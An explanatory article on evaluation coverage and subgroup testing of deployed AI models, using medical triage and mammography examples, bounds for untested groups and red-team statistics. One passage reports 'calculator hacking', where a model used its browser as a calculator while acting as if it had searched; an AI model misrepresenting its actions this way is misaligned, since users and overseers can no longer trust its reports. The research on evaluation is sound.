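# Evaluation coverage and subgroup performance testing of deployed AI models

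## Overall scores, subgroups and coverage

Evaluation coverage is the extent to which an AI model's tests include enough usable cases of each category that occurs when the model is used. A category can be any kind of person, input, setting, task or hazard, such as women over 65, messages in Punjabi or X-rays from one maker's machines. The cases in a category, or in a combination of categories, form a subgroup. Disaggregated evaluation means measuring and reporting performance separately for each subgroup. It requires coverage, because nobody can score a model on a subgroup that the tests left out.

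Many published evaluations report only a single overall score. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 200 papers from leading conferences on language processing, computer vision and medical imaging, and found that few broke their results down. Reporting is not much better for products already on sale. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) covered 545 studies of commercial AI for radiology. Only 77 gave both patient numbers and performance by sex, age or race and ethnicity, and recent studies were no more likely than older ones to report results by subgroup.

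### Test sets, labels and two basic measures

A test set is a collection of cases that developers keep out of a model's training and use afterwards to estimate how well it works. Each case has a label, the answer they treat as correct when they score the model's output. In medicine the usual term is "reference standard". The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* defines this as the "best available method" for establishing the truth, though even that method can be wrong.

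In an invented example, a health service uses a model to flag urgent patient messages so staff can read them first. The service gets 10,000 messages a month, about 10% of them urgent. Before release, the developers tested the model on 2,000 messages.

The task is real enough: *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (2026) presents a benchmark, or standard test, for ranking patients' messages by urgency. Suppose that 200 of the invented service's 2,000 test messages were urgent, and that the results came out like this:

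| | Model flags it | Model does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Not urgent | 90 | 1,710 | 1,800 |
| Total | 270 | 1,730 | 2,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly positive cases that the model flags. The positive cases here are urgent messages, and the model flagged 180 out of 200, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of truly negative cases that the model flags, which here is 90 out of 1,800, or 5%. Medical papers often give specificity instead, which is 100% minus the false positive rate. At these rates, the service would miss 100 urgent messages and have 450 false alarms in a typical month.

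Accuracy, the share of answers that are correct, is 94.5% in this table. It is a poor measure of performance when positives are rare, because a model that never flagged anything would still score 90%.

All of these figures depend on the labels. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a Google system that reads mammograms, the X-rays taken in breast screening. The system's sensitivity was 54% when a positive case meant any cancer found within 39 months, and 91% when it meant only a cancer detected at the screening visit. Labels based on human judgement are also uncertain. For *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025), people sorted 3,153 real messages to a maternal health organisation in India by urgency. When annotators independently relabelled 200 of the messages, the two sets of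 labels agreed 87.5% of the time.

### Why a good total can contain a bad subgroup

Suppose now that 180 of the invented service's 200 urgent test messages are in the country's main language and 20 are in a second language. The model flags 172 of the 180, which is 95.6%, and 8 of the 20, which is 40%. Overall sensitivity is still 180 out of 200:

$$0.9 \times 95.6\% + 0.1 \times 40\% = 86\% + 4\% = 90\%$$

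People who write in the second language have more than half of their urgent messages missed, and the headline figure is a respectable 90%. The general rule is that overall sensitivity, $S$, is an average of the subgroups' sensitivities, each weighted by the subgroup's share $w$ of the positive cases in the test set:

$$S = w_1S_1 + w_2S_2 + \dots + w_kS_k$$

The other measures are calculated the same way, but with different weights. The false positive rate weights each subgroup by its share of the negative cases, and accuracy weights it by its share of all cases. A subgroup that sends many messages but few urgent ones therefore has almost no effect on overall sensitivity, even if it makes up much of the test set.

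*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes an extreme case in which a system gets all 90 test cases from group A right and all 10 from group B wrong, yet has an overall accuracy of 90%.

The weights come from the test set, and the mix of subgroups in use may be different. If second-language speakers send 30% of the invented service's urgent messages rather than 10%, overall sensitivity falls to about 79% with no change in the model, and the service misses about 211 urgent messages a month instead of the 100 expected from the test. *Correcting Performance Estimation Bias in Imbalanced Classification with Minority Subconcepts* (2026) proposes reweighting the score to reduce this dependence on the test set's "accidental mixture". Reweighting gives a fairer total, but it does not help the people in the weak subgroup, whose results are still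 hidden in any total.

In the mammography study, 4,692 of the 115,973 women (4%) had their X-rays on a newer machine, the Hologic Selenia Dimensions. The AI system would have called back 10.9% of them for further checks, compared with 6.3% of the 77,840 women imaged on the same maker's older model. The overall rate was 6.5%. Because so few women were imaged on the newer machine, its extra callbacks added only about 0.2 percentage points to that rate.

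A callback rate counts everyone the system flags, ill or healthy, so it is not an error rate, but the jump still mattered. Kelly and colleagues later ran the system on live cases at two London screening services, without affecting anyone's care. In the first weeks it flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers had set the system's threshold on data about eight years older, and they attribute the shift partly to the newer machines. This risk was visible in the breakdown by machine but not in the overall figure.

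### Found weak, too few cases, never tested

A model can get a good overall score even if testers found it weak in a particular category, had too few cases to judge that category, or had no cases from it at all.

Testing the Indian messages by script revealed a weakness. Many speakers of Indian languages type in Roman letters instead of their language's own script. Khullar and colleagues compared eight language models on both kinds of message, using weighted F1, a score that combines sensitivity with the share of a model's positive answers that are correct. Scores were lower for Roman letters, by as much as 24 points in Nepali. Checking only sensitivity would have revealed little of the problem. Across the four best models, sensitivity to real emergencies fell only from 66.8% to 65.4%, while the share of non-emergencies wrongly labelled as emergencies nearly doubled, from 3.8% to 7.4%.

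The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. Developers can also work on a weakness once they know about it. When the researchers converted the romanized messages back into native script before classification, the score of one model, Qwen3-80B, rose from 70.5 to 78.0, matching its score on messages originally typed in native script.

When a subgroup has too few cases, a test may not show whether the system has a fault there. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested the same Google system on 45,602 women, comparing two human readers with one human reader plus the AI. For women whose images came from Siemens machines, a subgroup with 35 positive cases, sensitivity was 5.7 percentage points lower with the AI. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that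 the data can support, ran from 14.3 points lower to no difference, so the result could reflect a serious fault or chance.

Subgroups this small are normal even in large studies, because the precision of a sensitivity estimate is limited by the number of positive cases. Of the 29 subgroups that Warren and colleagues examined, 25 had fewer than 300 positive cases. The mixed-ethnicity subgroup in the larger mammography study had 1,132 women but only 21 positive cases. Kelly and colleagues estimate that a subgroup needs about 150 to 200 cancers, or 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, to measure the difference from human readers to within five points.

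How many cases are too few depends on the question, though. In the invented example, the model flagged 8 of 20 second-language cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval for sensitivity of about 22% to 61%. That range is too wide to be a useful estimate, but all of it lies far below the 95.6% for the main language, so 20 cases are enough to show a serious problem. Had the model flagged 17 of the 20, they would have been too few to tell whether there was a problem.

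Some categories have no test cases. Neither mammography study reports any images from Fuji machines, which make up 1% of the machines in the national screening programme, and both studies excluded women with breast implants. The lack of implant cases is a limit on the system's use, because its own rules also exclude those images and human readers would read them instead. The published rules do not exclude images from Fuji machines, so the model could be used on them without having been tested on them, which is a risk that someone ought to know about.

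Coverage also depends on which studies one counts. GE machines make up 31% of the national programme but produced the images for only 271 (0.6%) of the 45,602 women in the study by Warren and colleagues. In the larger study, the figure was 7%.

### What counts as a category

Most of the examples so far have involved subgroups defined by machine or alphabet. Sex, age and ethnicity also matter, and discussions of subgroups are often limited to them. The FDA's non-binding draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices, from January 2025, recommends breaking results down by patient characteristics, geographic site and the equipment that collects the data. It adds that developers may be unable to identify problems that affect a group when that group is underrepresented in the test data.

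*Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*, which covers products approved in Japan, found none with results broken down by age, sex, ethnicity or site. It found reported differences between equipment makers for three products. One tool for finding lung nodules had a sensitivity of 65% on GE equipment and 69% on Canon equipment, and its false alarms ranged from 1.3 to 2.0 per patient across makers.

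For the invented health service, the list of categories would include the language and script of a message, whether a patient or a carer wrote it, and which clinic or app it came through. The list should also include tasks if staff start using the model for something new, such as sorting requests for repeat prescriptions. It should include hazards, the dangers the model has to catch, because a model could be good at catching urgent messages about chest pain but poor at catching equally

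urgent ones that hint at an overdose.

A neglected category can be large. In the Indian sample, 702 of 860 Hindi messages and 383 of 523 Telugu messages were in Roman letters. According to Khullar and colleagues, most benchmarks overlook text written this way, so the usual tests for these two languages leave out most of what users type.

Every case also belongs to several categories at once, and a model may perform poorly on a particular combination of them. A subgroup defined by two or more attributes, such as women over 65, is called intersectional. Barocas and colleagues point to the Gender Shades study, in which three commercial systems for classifying gender from photographs had higher error rates for women with darker skin than for women overall or for people with darker skin overall. Separate breakdowns by sex and by skin tone would have understated the problem.

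### The order of work

A coverage audit systematically compares the categories a model will encounter with those its evaluation tested. The team first lists the categories the model will encounter, because otherwise it can only break results down by the attributes its test set records. It then measures coverage by counting the usable cases for each category and for the combinations that matter. After the audit, the team records the gaps, distinguishing "too few cases" from "no cases", so that later readers do not mistake a blank for a pass.

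The team then tests the model on each subgroup, gathering new cases for categories that have too few. A difference between two subgroups may come from the model, the labels, chance or a harder mix of cases in one of them, so the results need interpreting before anyone acts on them.

Monitoring comes last and continues for as long as the model is in use. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) observe in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* that tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings that cannot account for real-world conditions. The invented service may open a clinic in a new district or change its app, and within a month receive kinds of messages that were not on the original list.

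## What an overall score reveals about an untested group

An overall score limits how badly a model can have done on a subgroup, as long as that subgroup was in the test. The invented health service's model missed 20 of the 200 urgent messages in its test, so no subgroup can have had more than 20 misses. A subgroup with 100 urgent messages would therefore have a sensitivity of at least 80%. But only 20 of the urgent messages were in the second language, so the model could have missed all of them and still had the same overall score.

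### The lowest and highest possible scores

Let $S$ be the overall score, $x$ the subgroup's share of the scored cases, $s$ the subgroup's own score and $r$ the score on everyone else. The overall score is the weighted average of the two:

$$S = xs + (1-x)r$$

The subgroup's score is lowest when all the errors fall on it and the model gets everyone else right. Setting $r$ to 1 and solving for $s$ gives

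$$s_{\min} = 1 - \frac{1-S}{x}$$

If the model makes more errors than the subgroup has cases, this formula gives a negative number, and the true minimum is zero. The subgroup's score is highest when the model gets every case outside the subgroup wrong. Setting $r$ to 0 gives $s_{\max} = S/x$, capped at 100%.

The maximum is seldom informative, because it is below 100% only when the subgroup's share of the cases is larger than the overall score. The minimum is more useful, but it is above zero only when the subgroup's share is larger than the overall error rate. A model that is right 95% of the time could be wrong every time for a group that makes up 5% of the test. These are the lowest possible scores for subgroups of various sizes:

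| Overall score | Subgroup is 50% of cases | 25% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 80% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 95% | 90% | 80% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 99% | 98% | 96% | 90% | 80% | 0% |

Walston and colleagues found in a review that few radiology studies report results by subgroup. They applied the formula for the minimum to Lunit Insight CXR, a commercial product that reads chest X-rays. Its sensitivity averaged 84% across 64 published figures, and women made up 47% of the patients on average. The sensitivity for women could therefore be as low as 1 − 0.16/0.47, or 66%. Asian patients made up about 14% of a typical dataset in the review. That is less than the 16% of positive cases that the product missed, so their sensitivity could be zero. The published average doesn't rule out these minimums, but nothing suggests that the product really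 does this badly for either group.

Walston and colleagues also used the subgroup's share of all patients as $x$, but an exact answer for sensitivity requires its share of the positive cases. If women were 47% of the patients but 35% of those with the disease, their minimum sensitivity would be 54%, not 66%. If they were 60% of those with the disease, it would be 73%. The formula is also exact only within a single test set, so applying it to averages from 27 studies gives an illustration, not a true limit.

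Results broken down by some other attribute can narrow the range. Suppose the invented service publishes its test results by clinic but not by language. Clinic A had 176 urgent messages, 2 of them in the second language, and the model missed 8 of the 176. Clinic B had 24, of which 18 were in the second language, and the model missed 12. Only 6 of clinic B's urgent messages were in the main language, so between 6 and 12 of its misses were in the second language. Clinic A adds at most 2 more. The model therefore missed between 6 and 14 of the 20 second-language messages, so its sensitivity on them was between 30% and 70%, whereas the overall score alone allowed anything from 0% to 100%.

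The sociologists Duncan and Davis introduced this "method of bounds" in 1953. *Monotone Ecological Inference* (Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues, 2025) proves that the range is sharp, meaning that every value inside it fits the data and only further information can narrow it. The ranges are often wide. When the researchers applied the method to county totals alone, they could not rule out that US Democrats and Republicans had equal Covid-19 vaccination rates. They cut the width of the range by about 67% by assuming that local conditions, such as county rules and social norms, reinforce any difference between neighbours of different parties. Individual records of about a million people supported that assumption.

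### Groups missing from the test

None of these calculations works for a group with no cases in the test. Its share $x$ is zero, so its score has no effect on the weighted average, and both formulas would require dividing by zero. The model could score anywhere from 0% to 100% on that group whatever the overall result, even if the overall score is perfect and every tested subgroup's score is therefore perfect too.

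It is still possible to put limits on how the model performs across everyone who uses it. Suppose that a later version of the invented service's model catches 92% of urgent messages in the categories that its test covered, and that 3% of the urgent messages the service receives are in categories the test did not cover. Call the first figure $a$ and the second $u$, and let $b$ be the unknown sensitivity for the untested categories. Sensitivity in use is then

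$$D = (1-u)a + ub$$

Since $b$ must lie between 0 and 1, the limits are

$$(1-u)a \;\le\; D \;\le\; (1-u)a + u$$

With these numbers, sensitivity in use is between 89.2% and 92.2%. A service with a target of 85% would meet it even in the worst case, where the model misses every urgent message from the untested categories. With 1,000 urgent messages a month, that would mean missing all 30 from those categories. The range is narrow because the untested group is small, so it doesn't show how well the model serves that group.

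Measuring overall sensitivity after release would not give a reliable estimate for the untested group either. If overall sensitivity in use were 91%, the formula would give 59% for the untested group. If it were 90%, the formula would give 25%. A one-point error in the overall figure changes the group's estimate by more than 30 points, and one-point errors are common. If the 92% came from catching 184 of 200 messages, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 87% to 95%.

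Economists use the same bound for surveys that some people do not answer. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, points out that the bound's width equals the share of outcomes that nobody observed, so a larger sample with the same share missing does not narrow it. If the invented service tested another 10,000 messages from the categories it already covers, the range would still be three points wide.

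The bound assumes that the service knows $u$ and that the model performs as well in use as it did in testing on the covered categories, and either assumption can fail. The bound also gives little information when $u$ is large. About 82% of the Hindi messages that Khullar and colleagues studied were in Roman letters, so even a perfect score on a test in native script alone would show only that the model gets between about 18% and 100% of all the messages right.

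### What a few tests without a failure show

Testing even a few cases from a missing group narrows the range of 0% to 100% quickly. Suppose that testers try $n$ cases and the model gets them all right. If its true failure rate for the group is $p$, and the cases are independent of one another, the chance of such a run is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5%:

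$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications, and said it was accurate for more than 30 cases.

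If the invented service's model flags all 60 urgent messages from a category that was missing before, its failure rate there is probably no higher than 5%. With 20 messages, the rule of three gives a limit of 15%, slightly above the exact limit of 14%. A model that flags all 20 could therefore still miss about one urgent message in seven, but the result rules out the complete failure that the overall score allowed.

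When a test finds no errors, the upper limit on a subgroup's failure rate depends on the number of cases from that subgroup. The rule of three puts the 95% upper limit at about 3 divided by the number of cases. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, the rule also applies within subgroups such as age groups. If a model makes no errors in a test of 2,000 cases, the upper limit on its overall failure rate is 0.15%, but the limit for a subgroup with 30 of those cases is 10%.

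Under this rule, showing that a serious failure is rare takes a large test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to tests in which people try to get harmful answers out of a model. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set, the upper limit on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%. With 2,100 prompts, the limit is 0.14%. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 would have a 59% chance of giving none in a test of 520. To show that its model misses fewer than one in 1,000 messages hinting at an overdose, the invented service would need to test about 3,000 such messages with no misses.

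Those figures assume that the cases are independent, but in test sets they often aren't. Many prompts may be rewordings of one another, and a model that handles one rewording will tend to handle the rest. The usual correction divides the number of cases by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the average number of cases in a cluster and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. With clusters of ten and a correlation of only 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones, and the upper limit roughly doubles to 1.1%. Kaur treats the correction as an approximation and recommends modelling the clusters directly. For the invented service, 60 messages from six patients would be a much weaker test than one message each from 60 patients.

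A clean result also applies only to the kind of case that the testers tried. Kaur shows that a test sets no upper limit on failures in actual use without some assumption linking the two, since all the failures could come from inputs that are nearly absent from the test but common in use. Kaur also compared AdvBench and a similar set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real questions from chatbot users. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real questions. This is partly by design, because the prompts imitate malicious users and most users are not malicious. The comparison does not show how well the test prompts match real attacks.

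### Arguments for and against extrapolation

Every team extrapolates to some extent, because no test can include every dialect, phone and illness. A team that refused would have to treat every untested group as a possible total failure, and could hardly release anything. Manski notes that the statistician William Cochran, who had helped to propose worst-case calculations for surveys with missing answers, later played them down because the ranges they produced were too wide to be useful.

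The usual alternative is to assume the missing cases are like the observed ones. For the invented service, this means assuming sensitivity is also 92% in the untested categories. Manski considers such assumptions "rarely" credible outside well-run randomised experiments, and describes a general trade-off in which stronger assumptions give more precise but less credible conclusions.

The groups missing from tests of AI models are often the ones that the models serve worst. A language with little text online gives a model less to learn from, and test questions in it are probably also harder to find. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) gave open-weight models the same school mathematics problems in 15 languages. The amount of web text in a language influenced scores more than any other language feature they examined. It is therefore likely to be too optimistic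 to assume that a model will do as well in an untested language as in the tested ones.

Extrapolating from a tested group to an untested one is easier to defend when the model's errors would have the same causes in both. *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis* tested GPT-4o and the medical model Meditron3-70B on 4,917 cases in ten languages and found consistent performance across them. The researchers built every case from a standard list of symptoms, using official translations and a fixed template for each language. This removed slang, misspellings and vague descriptions, so the remaining difficulty was mostly medical and much the same in every language. Real patients do not write from templates, which limits how far the result applies to a service like the invented one.

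In the Indian messages, the causes of error differed between scripts, so testing a model only on native script might not have shown what mistakes it would make with Roman letters. Khullar and colleagues found that, across the four best models, the share of non-emergencies wrongly labelled as having too little information rose from 12.8% in native script to 25.2% in Roman letters. When the models explained their wrong answers, phrases such as "message vague" were typical for Roman letters, while clinical terms such as "chest indrawing" were typical for native script. To check whether patients writing in Roman letters just had different problems, the researchers put 453 standard medical prompts into both scripts. Scores for Roman letters were still 5.4 points lower on average.

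Another argument is that the untested inputs resemble tested ones. Enevoldsen and colleagues tested this by leaving out each language in turn and predicting its results from the others. They based their predictions on the model's size, whether it reasoned step by step before answering, the amount of web text in the language and how far the language's grammar differs from that of English. They predicted a language's average difficulty to within 3.2 percentage points, and a particular model's score in that language to within 6.0 points. The 6.0-point error was 39% smaller than that of a simple prediction from averages.

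So resemblance can be informative, at least for school arithmetic. The typical error was six points, but some errors were much larger. Apertus-70B was predicted to score 75% in English but scored 23%, and several large models did much worse in Estonian than predicted. The features of a language explained 92% of the differences in average difficulty between languages, but only 23% of the variation in how individual models did in particular languages. A team about to release a model needs to know how that model will do in each language, which was harder to predict than a language's average difficulty.

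Choosing which resemblance to rely on also takes judgement. *HealMed* (2026), a medical benchmark in nine languages, groups Thai with Swahili and Zulu because all three have fewer language resources than the other six. On multiple-choice and reasoning questions, average accuracy was 5.9 points lower in Thai than in English, close to the falls of 6.1 points in Japanese and 6.5 in Chinese. It was 15.4 points lower in Swahili and 28.9 in Zulu. An evaluator who assumed that accuracy would fall as much in Zulu as in Thai, because the two are in the same group, would have overestimated accuracy in Zulu by 23 points.

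Teams may also cite how well other models did with the untested group. Differences between groups often run in the same direction across related models. In *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026), nearly all of 56 language models did worse on medical tasks in languages such as Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. That is a good reason to expect a new model to do worse in those languages too, but it doesn't show by how much. Two of the open models in *HealMed*, Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma-3-27B, had almost the same overall accuracy (65.0% and 65.3%). But accuracy in the three lower-resource languages was 26.8 points lower than in the other six for Qwen, and 9.7 points lower for Gemma.

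Evidence from related models can also lead to predictions that are too pessimistic. In *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (2026), every model except OpenAI's o3 had a gap between languages in its overall score, so a prediction based on the other models would have wrongly expected a gap for o3.

The same is true of products that do a single narrow job. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* compared several algorithms that look for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. In validation in India, their sensitivities ranged from 59.7% to 97.7% and their specificities from 14.3% to 96.0%, so a hospital could not have learned much about one product from the results of another. Some do work well in practice. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in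 India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) checked a random sample of 4,537 from more than 600,000 patients whom one such algorithm had screened. Its sensitivity for severe disease or worse was 97.0% and its specificity 96.4%. Confidence in that product rests on this check of its own patients, not on its similarity to other products.

A small amount of direct evidence can also improve a prediction. When Enevoldsen and colleagues added results from ten question templates in the left-out language, the typical error for a particular model fell from 6.0 points to 4.2. Machine-translating an existing test is a cheap way to get a few such cases, but their quality matters. *HealMed* compares questions before and after medical experts corrected the machine translations. The corrections changed measured accuracy by an average of 4.9 points in Thai and 5.8 in Zulu. The tasks are different, but these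 changes are about as large as the error Enevoldsen and colleagues made without any test in the language.

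## Listing the categories a deployed model must handle

A team can gather test cases only for categories it has thought of, and no single source will supply the full list.

### Where the categories come from

Most lists start with the intended use, which the developer has usually written down already. *Representation in AI Evaluations* (Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that reads street signs in the United States, Indonesia, Japan and the UK. The intended use gives the team four countries to test, but they still have to work out that old signs, rural roads and poor light might matter too. A statement of intended use may also name the users, such as doctors who use a model to read X-rays, but omit other people affected, such as the patients harmed by the model's mistakes.

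A census shows who lives in an area, including people who have never used the service. But governments choose census categories for their own purposes, and a count of Hindi speakers would not show that most of those in the Indian message sample typed in Roman letters. Population size is also a poor guide to how many test cases a group needs. In another example from Bergman and colleagues, a filter for hate speech in Portuguese must handle the word "bicha", which means a queue in Portugal and is a slur in Brazil. A random sample of Portuguese web text would be mostly Brazilian, so a test built from it might never include the innocent meaning.

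Discrimination law gives a team a minimum list of personal characteristics to check, such as race and sex, but it was not written with software errors in mind. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) notes that dialect may be the most important attribute when testing a toxic-language filter, while a legal audit of the same filter might have to look at protected groups.

Complaints and incident reports can reveal failures that nobody predicted, but only if somebody notices and reports them. A patient of the invented health service who waits too long for a reply may not know that a model contributed to the delay. *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (Madaio, Egede and colleagues, 2022) describes interviews and workshops with 33 practitioners at three technology companies. Some of them wanted to prioritise failures that might go viral, which favours groups with a voice on social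 media.

People who know the setting can fill many of these gaps. A receptionist at the invented service might know that adult children often write on behalf of their parents, which a team would not learn from a census or a law. The practitioners whom Madaio and colleagues interviewed wanted this kind of advice, but their companies usually consulted only customers and users, so the practitioners relied on their own experience. One worried that the team might be looking for different harms from those that customers suffered.

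### What chatbot logs contain and leave out

Once a model is in use, its logs show what people actually ask it to do. These logs are especially valuable for general-purpose chatbots, whose intended use excludes few kinds of requests.

*LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (Liu, Xie and Jiang, 2026) compares about 6,000 real questions to chatbots about climate change with ClimaQA, a benchmark generated from textbooks. Atmospheric science's share of the benchmark was about 63 percentage points larger than its share of the real questions. Users asked much more about policy and the energy transition, which the benchmark barely covered, and they more often wanted advice or help with writing. The comparison involves only one benchmark, but it shows how user logs can supply tasks and topics that a textbook-based benchmark can miss.

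In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. They measured how often the replies fell into 20 categories of misbehaviour, analysing about 1.3 million conversations across four releases. Where the rate of a misbehaviour changed substantially after release, the method correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of prompts chosen because they had caused problems before.

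The method can also reveal categories that were not on the list. In a retrospective test, it detected "calculator hacking", in which a model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. But even with this category known, its predicted rate for a later model, GPT-5.4, was 21 times too low, mainly because the simulation did not reproduce the real conditions closely enough.

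Williams and colleagues left business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data out of their sample. Even a large random sample can miss rare failures. If a disastrous failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a random sample of one million has only about a 10% chance of including one.

Outside researchers can do something similar with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Estimates of misbehaviour based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's own recent data. Many benchmarks now draw on public logs, but the way they select tasks can remove categories again. According to a review in *K-Bench* (2026), WildBench picked 1,024 challenging tasks from over a million conversations, and RealClawBench keeps a task only if a program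 can check the answer.

The most serious gap in any log is the people missing from it. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) covers 686,722 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from 2024. In Asia and Africa, people used English more than their estimated knowledge of it would suggest, and African languages were almost absent. The study also excluded anyone with fewer than five conversations, so it would miss people who gave up early after getting poor answers.

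Poor performance may stop people from using a model at all. Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025), in *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, estimated that the share of people using AI was about 2 percentage points lower in countries whose main language has little text online, after adjusting for income, internet access and other factors. The actual share in those countries was 10%. The estimate is rough, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.8 points, and a comparison between countries cannot prove what caused the gap. Models have also improved in many languages since. Still, a team that relies on logs alone may see little use by a group the model serves badly, conclude that it need not test for that group, and so leave the poor performance unfixed.

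### Checking one list against another

To list hazards, a team can borrow from existing taxonomies, which are structured lists of risks. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, July 2026) counts at least 74 AI risk taxonomies and describes the latest version of Eticas's own, which has 70 active subcategories in 10 categories. The authors work for Eticas, which sells AI audits, and they declare that interest.

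They compared the taxonomy with 18 laws, standards and other frameworks. One result is a coverage map, a table with a row for each of eight published Eticas categories and marks showing which frameworks recognise it. They point out that this map cannot reveal a category missing from the taxonomy, because that category has no row. Similarly, if the invented health service forgot to list overdoses, it could fill every row of its table with test cases and still have none about overdoses.

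Finding a category missing from a list requires checking it against a complete list made by someone else. Galdon Clavell and colleagues compared their taxonomy with the twelve risk areas for generative AI published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The taxonomy covered seven directly and four partially, but did not cover intellectual property. It does include leaks of confidential information, but they consider copyright and patent questions beyond what an audit of a system can measure, and they chose to report the gap rather than claim a weak match.

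This check can reveal a missing category only if it is on NIST's list, which dates from July 2024. Eticas has a category for AI agents, which plan and act with little human involvement, but its own map shows no match for it in the NIST document. A taxonomy that omitted agents could therefore have passed. Checking against several lists, including recent ones, reduces this risk. General taxonomies also won't name the hazards of a particular job. None is likely to distinguish chest pain from a hint of an overdose, so the invented service would still have to ask its nurses.

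### How finely to divide

Suppose that the invented service's patients write in three languages, that it divides them into two age bands, and that messages arrive through two channels, an app and a website. Each combination is a cell, and there are

$$3 \times 2 \times 2 = 12$$

of them. Adding sex, script and whether a patient or a carer wrote the message, with two values each, raises the number to 96. The service's test had 200 urgent messages, an average of about 17 for each of the 12 cells but only 2 for each of the 96. The real spread would be more uneven. If 2% of the urgent messages were in the third language, its four cells would share four messages.

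Using too few categories is also risky, because it can hide a combination of categories on which the model performs poorly, such as the one in the Gender Shades study. Bergman and colleagues see no ideal point at which to stop dividing, since language and identity often vary continuously and the cost of labelled data usually sets the limit.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues have a useful rule for hazards. They split a category if testing it would take two methods, and merge two categories if testers would always test them together. Results can also vary within a category depending on how the test is run. They cite published results for an early version of GPT-4 that had been given people's email addresses. It disclosed them in 0% of trials when simply asked, 51% after seeing one example of a disclosure, and 84% after three. Reporting only the average, 45%, would hide both the good result and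 the very bad one.

It makes sense to split people into groups where there is some reason to expect the model's errors, or the harm from those errors, to differ. It also helps to record more detail than the report will use, privacy permitting. For example, a team that records only "over 65" instead of ages in years can't later look separately at people over 85.

### Which categories to test first

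Few teams can test everything on the list. A simple way to rank categories is to multiply how often each occurs, how likely the model is to fail on it, and how much harm a failure does. Here are three untested categories for the invented service, with guesses for the last two factors:

| Category | Urgent messages a month | Expected share missed | Harm per miss | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a carer | 100 | 10% | 1 | 10 |
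| Second language in Roman letters | 40 | 40% | 1 | 16 |
| Hints at an overdose | 10 | 30% | 10 | 30 |

The rarest category ranks first and the most common ranks last, but this order depends heavily on the guesses. If a missed overdose were only 3 times as harmful as another miss, the overdose category's product would be 9 and it would rank last. Evidence for the expected share missed can come from complaints, related models or the amount of training text in a language.

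Some practitioners in the study by Madaio and colleagues suggested a similar calculation. The researchers object that it can favour large groups over smaller ones that are worse off, and that the teams had little contact with the people whose harm they were estimating. Setting aside a minimum number of cases for every group, whatever its rank, would help with the first problem. Other ways of ranking were worse. Three of the seven teams that completed the workshops considered how easy a problem would be to fix, and one gave British English as an example, although its speakers are unlikely to get especially poor results. Teams also favoured groups they already had data on and markets that mattered to the business.

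### Attributes that nobody recorded

Some categories on the list will be impossible to test with existing data because nobody recorded who belongs to them. The invented service has data on which channel a message came through, but it may have none on the sender's ethnicity.

The most direct remedy is to ask people how they identify. Self-report is usually the best evidence of identity, but some people decline, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. Rules can also prevent teams from asking. US lenders generally may not collect an applicant's race, except for mortgages, where they must. Several teams that Madaio and colleagues studied could not get demographic data because of their companies' privacy rules, and considered asking their coworkers for it. One participant objected that this would include only "people who type like us".

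Another option is to infer the attribute from a proxy, meaning other information that correlates with it. A common American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, uses a person's surname and the area where they live. Let $f_A$ be the share of people with that surname who belong to racial group A, and $h_A$ the share of all of group A that lives in that area. The estimated chance that the person belongs to A is then

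$$\frac{f_A h_A}{f_A h_A + f_B h_B + \dots}$$

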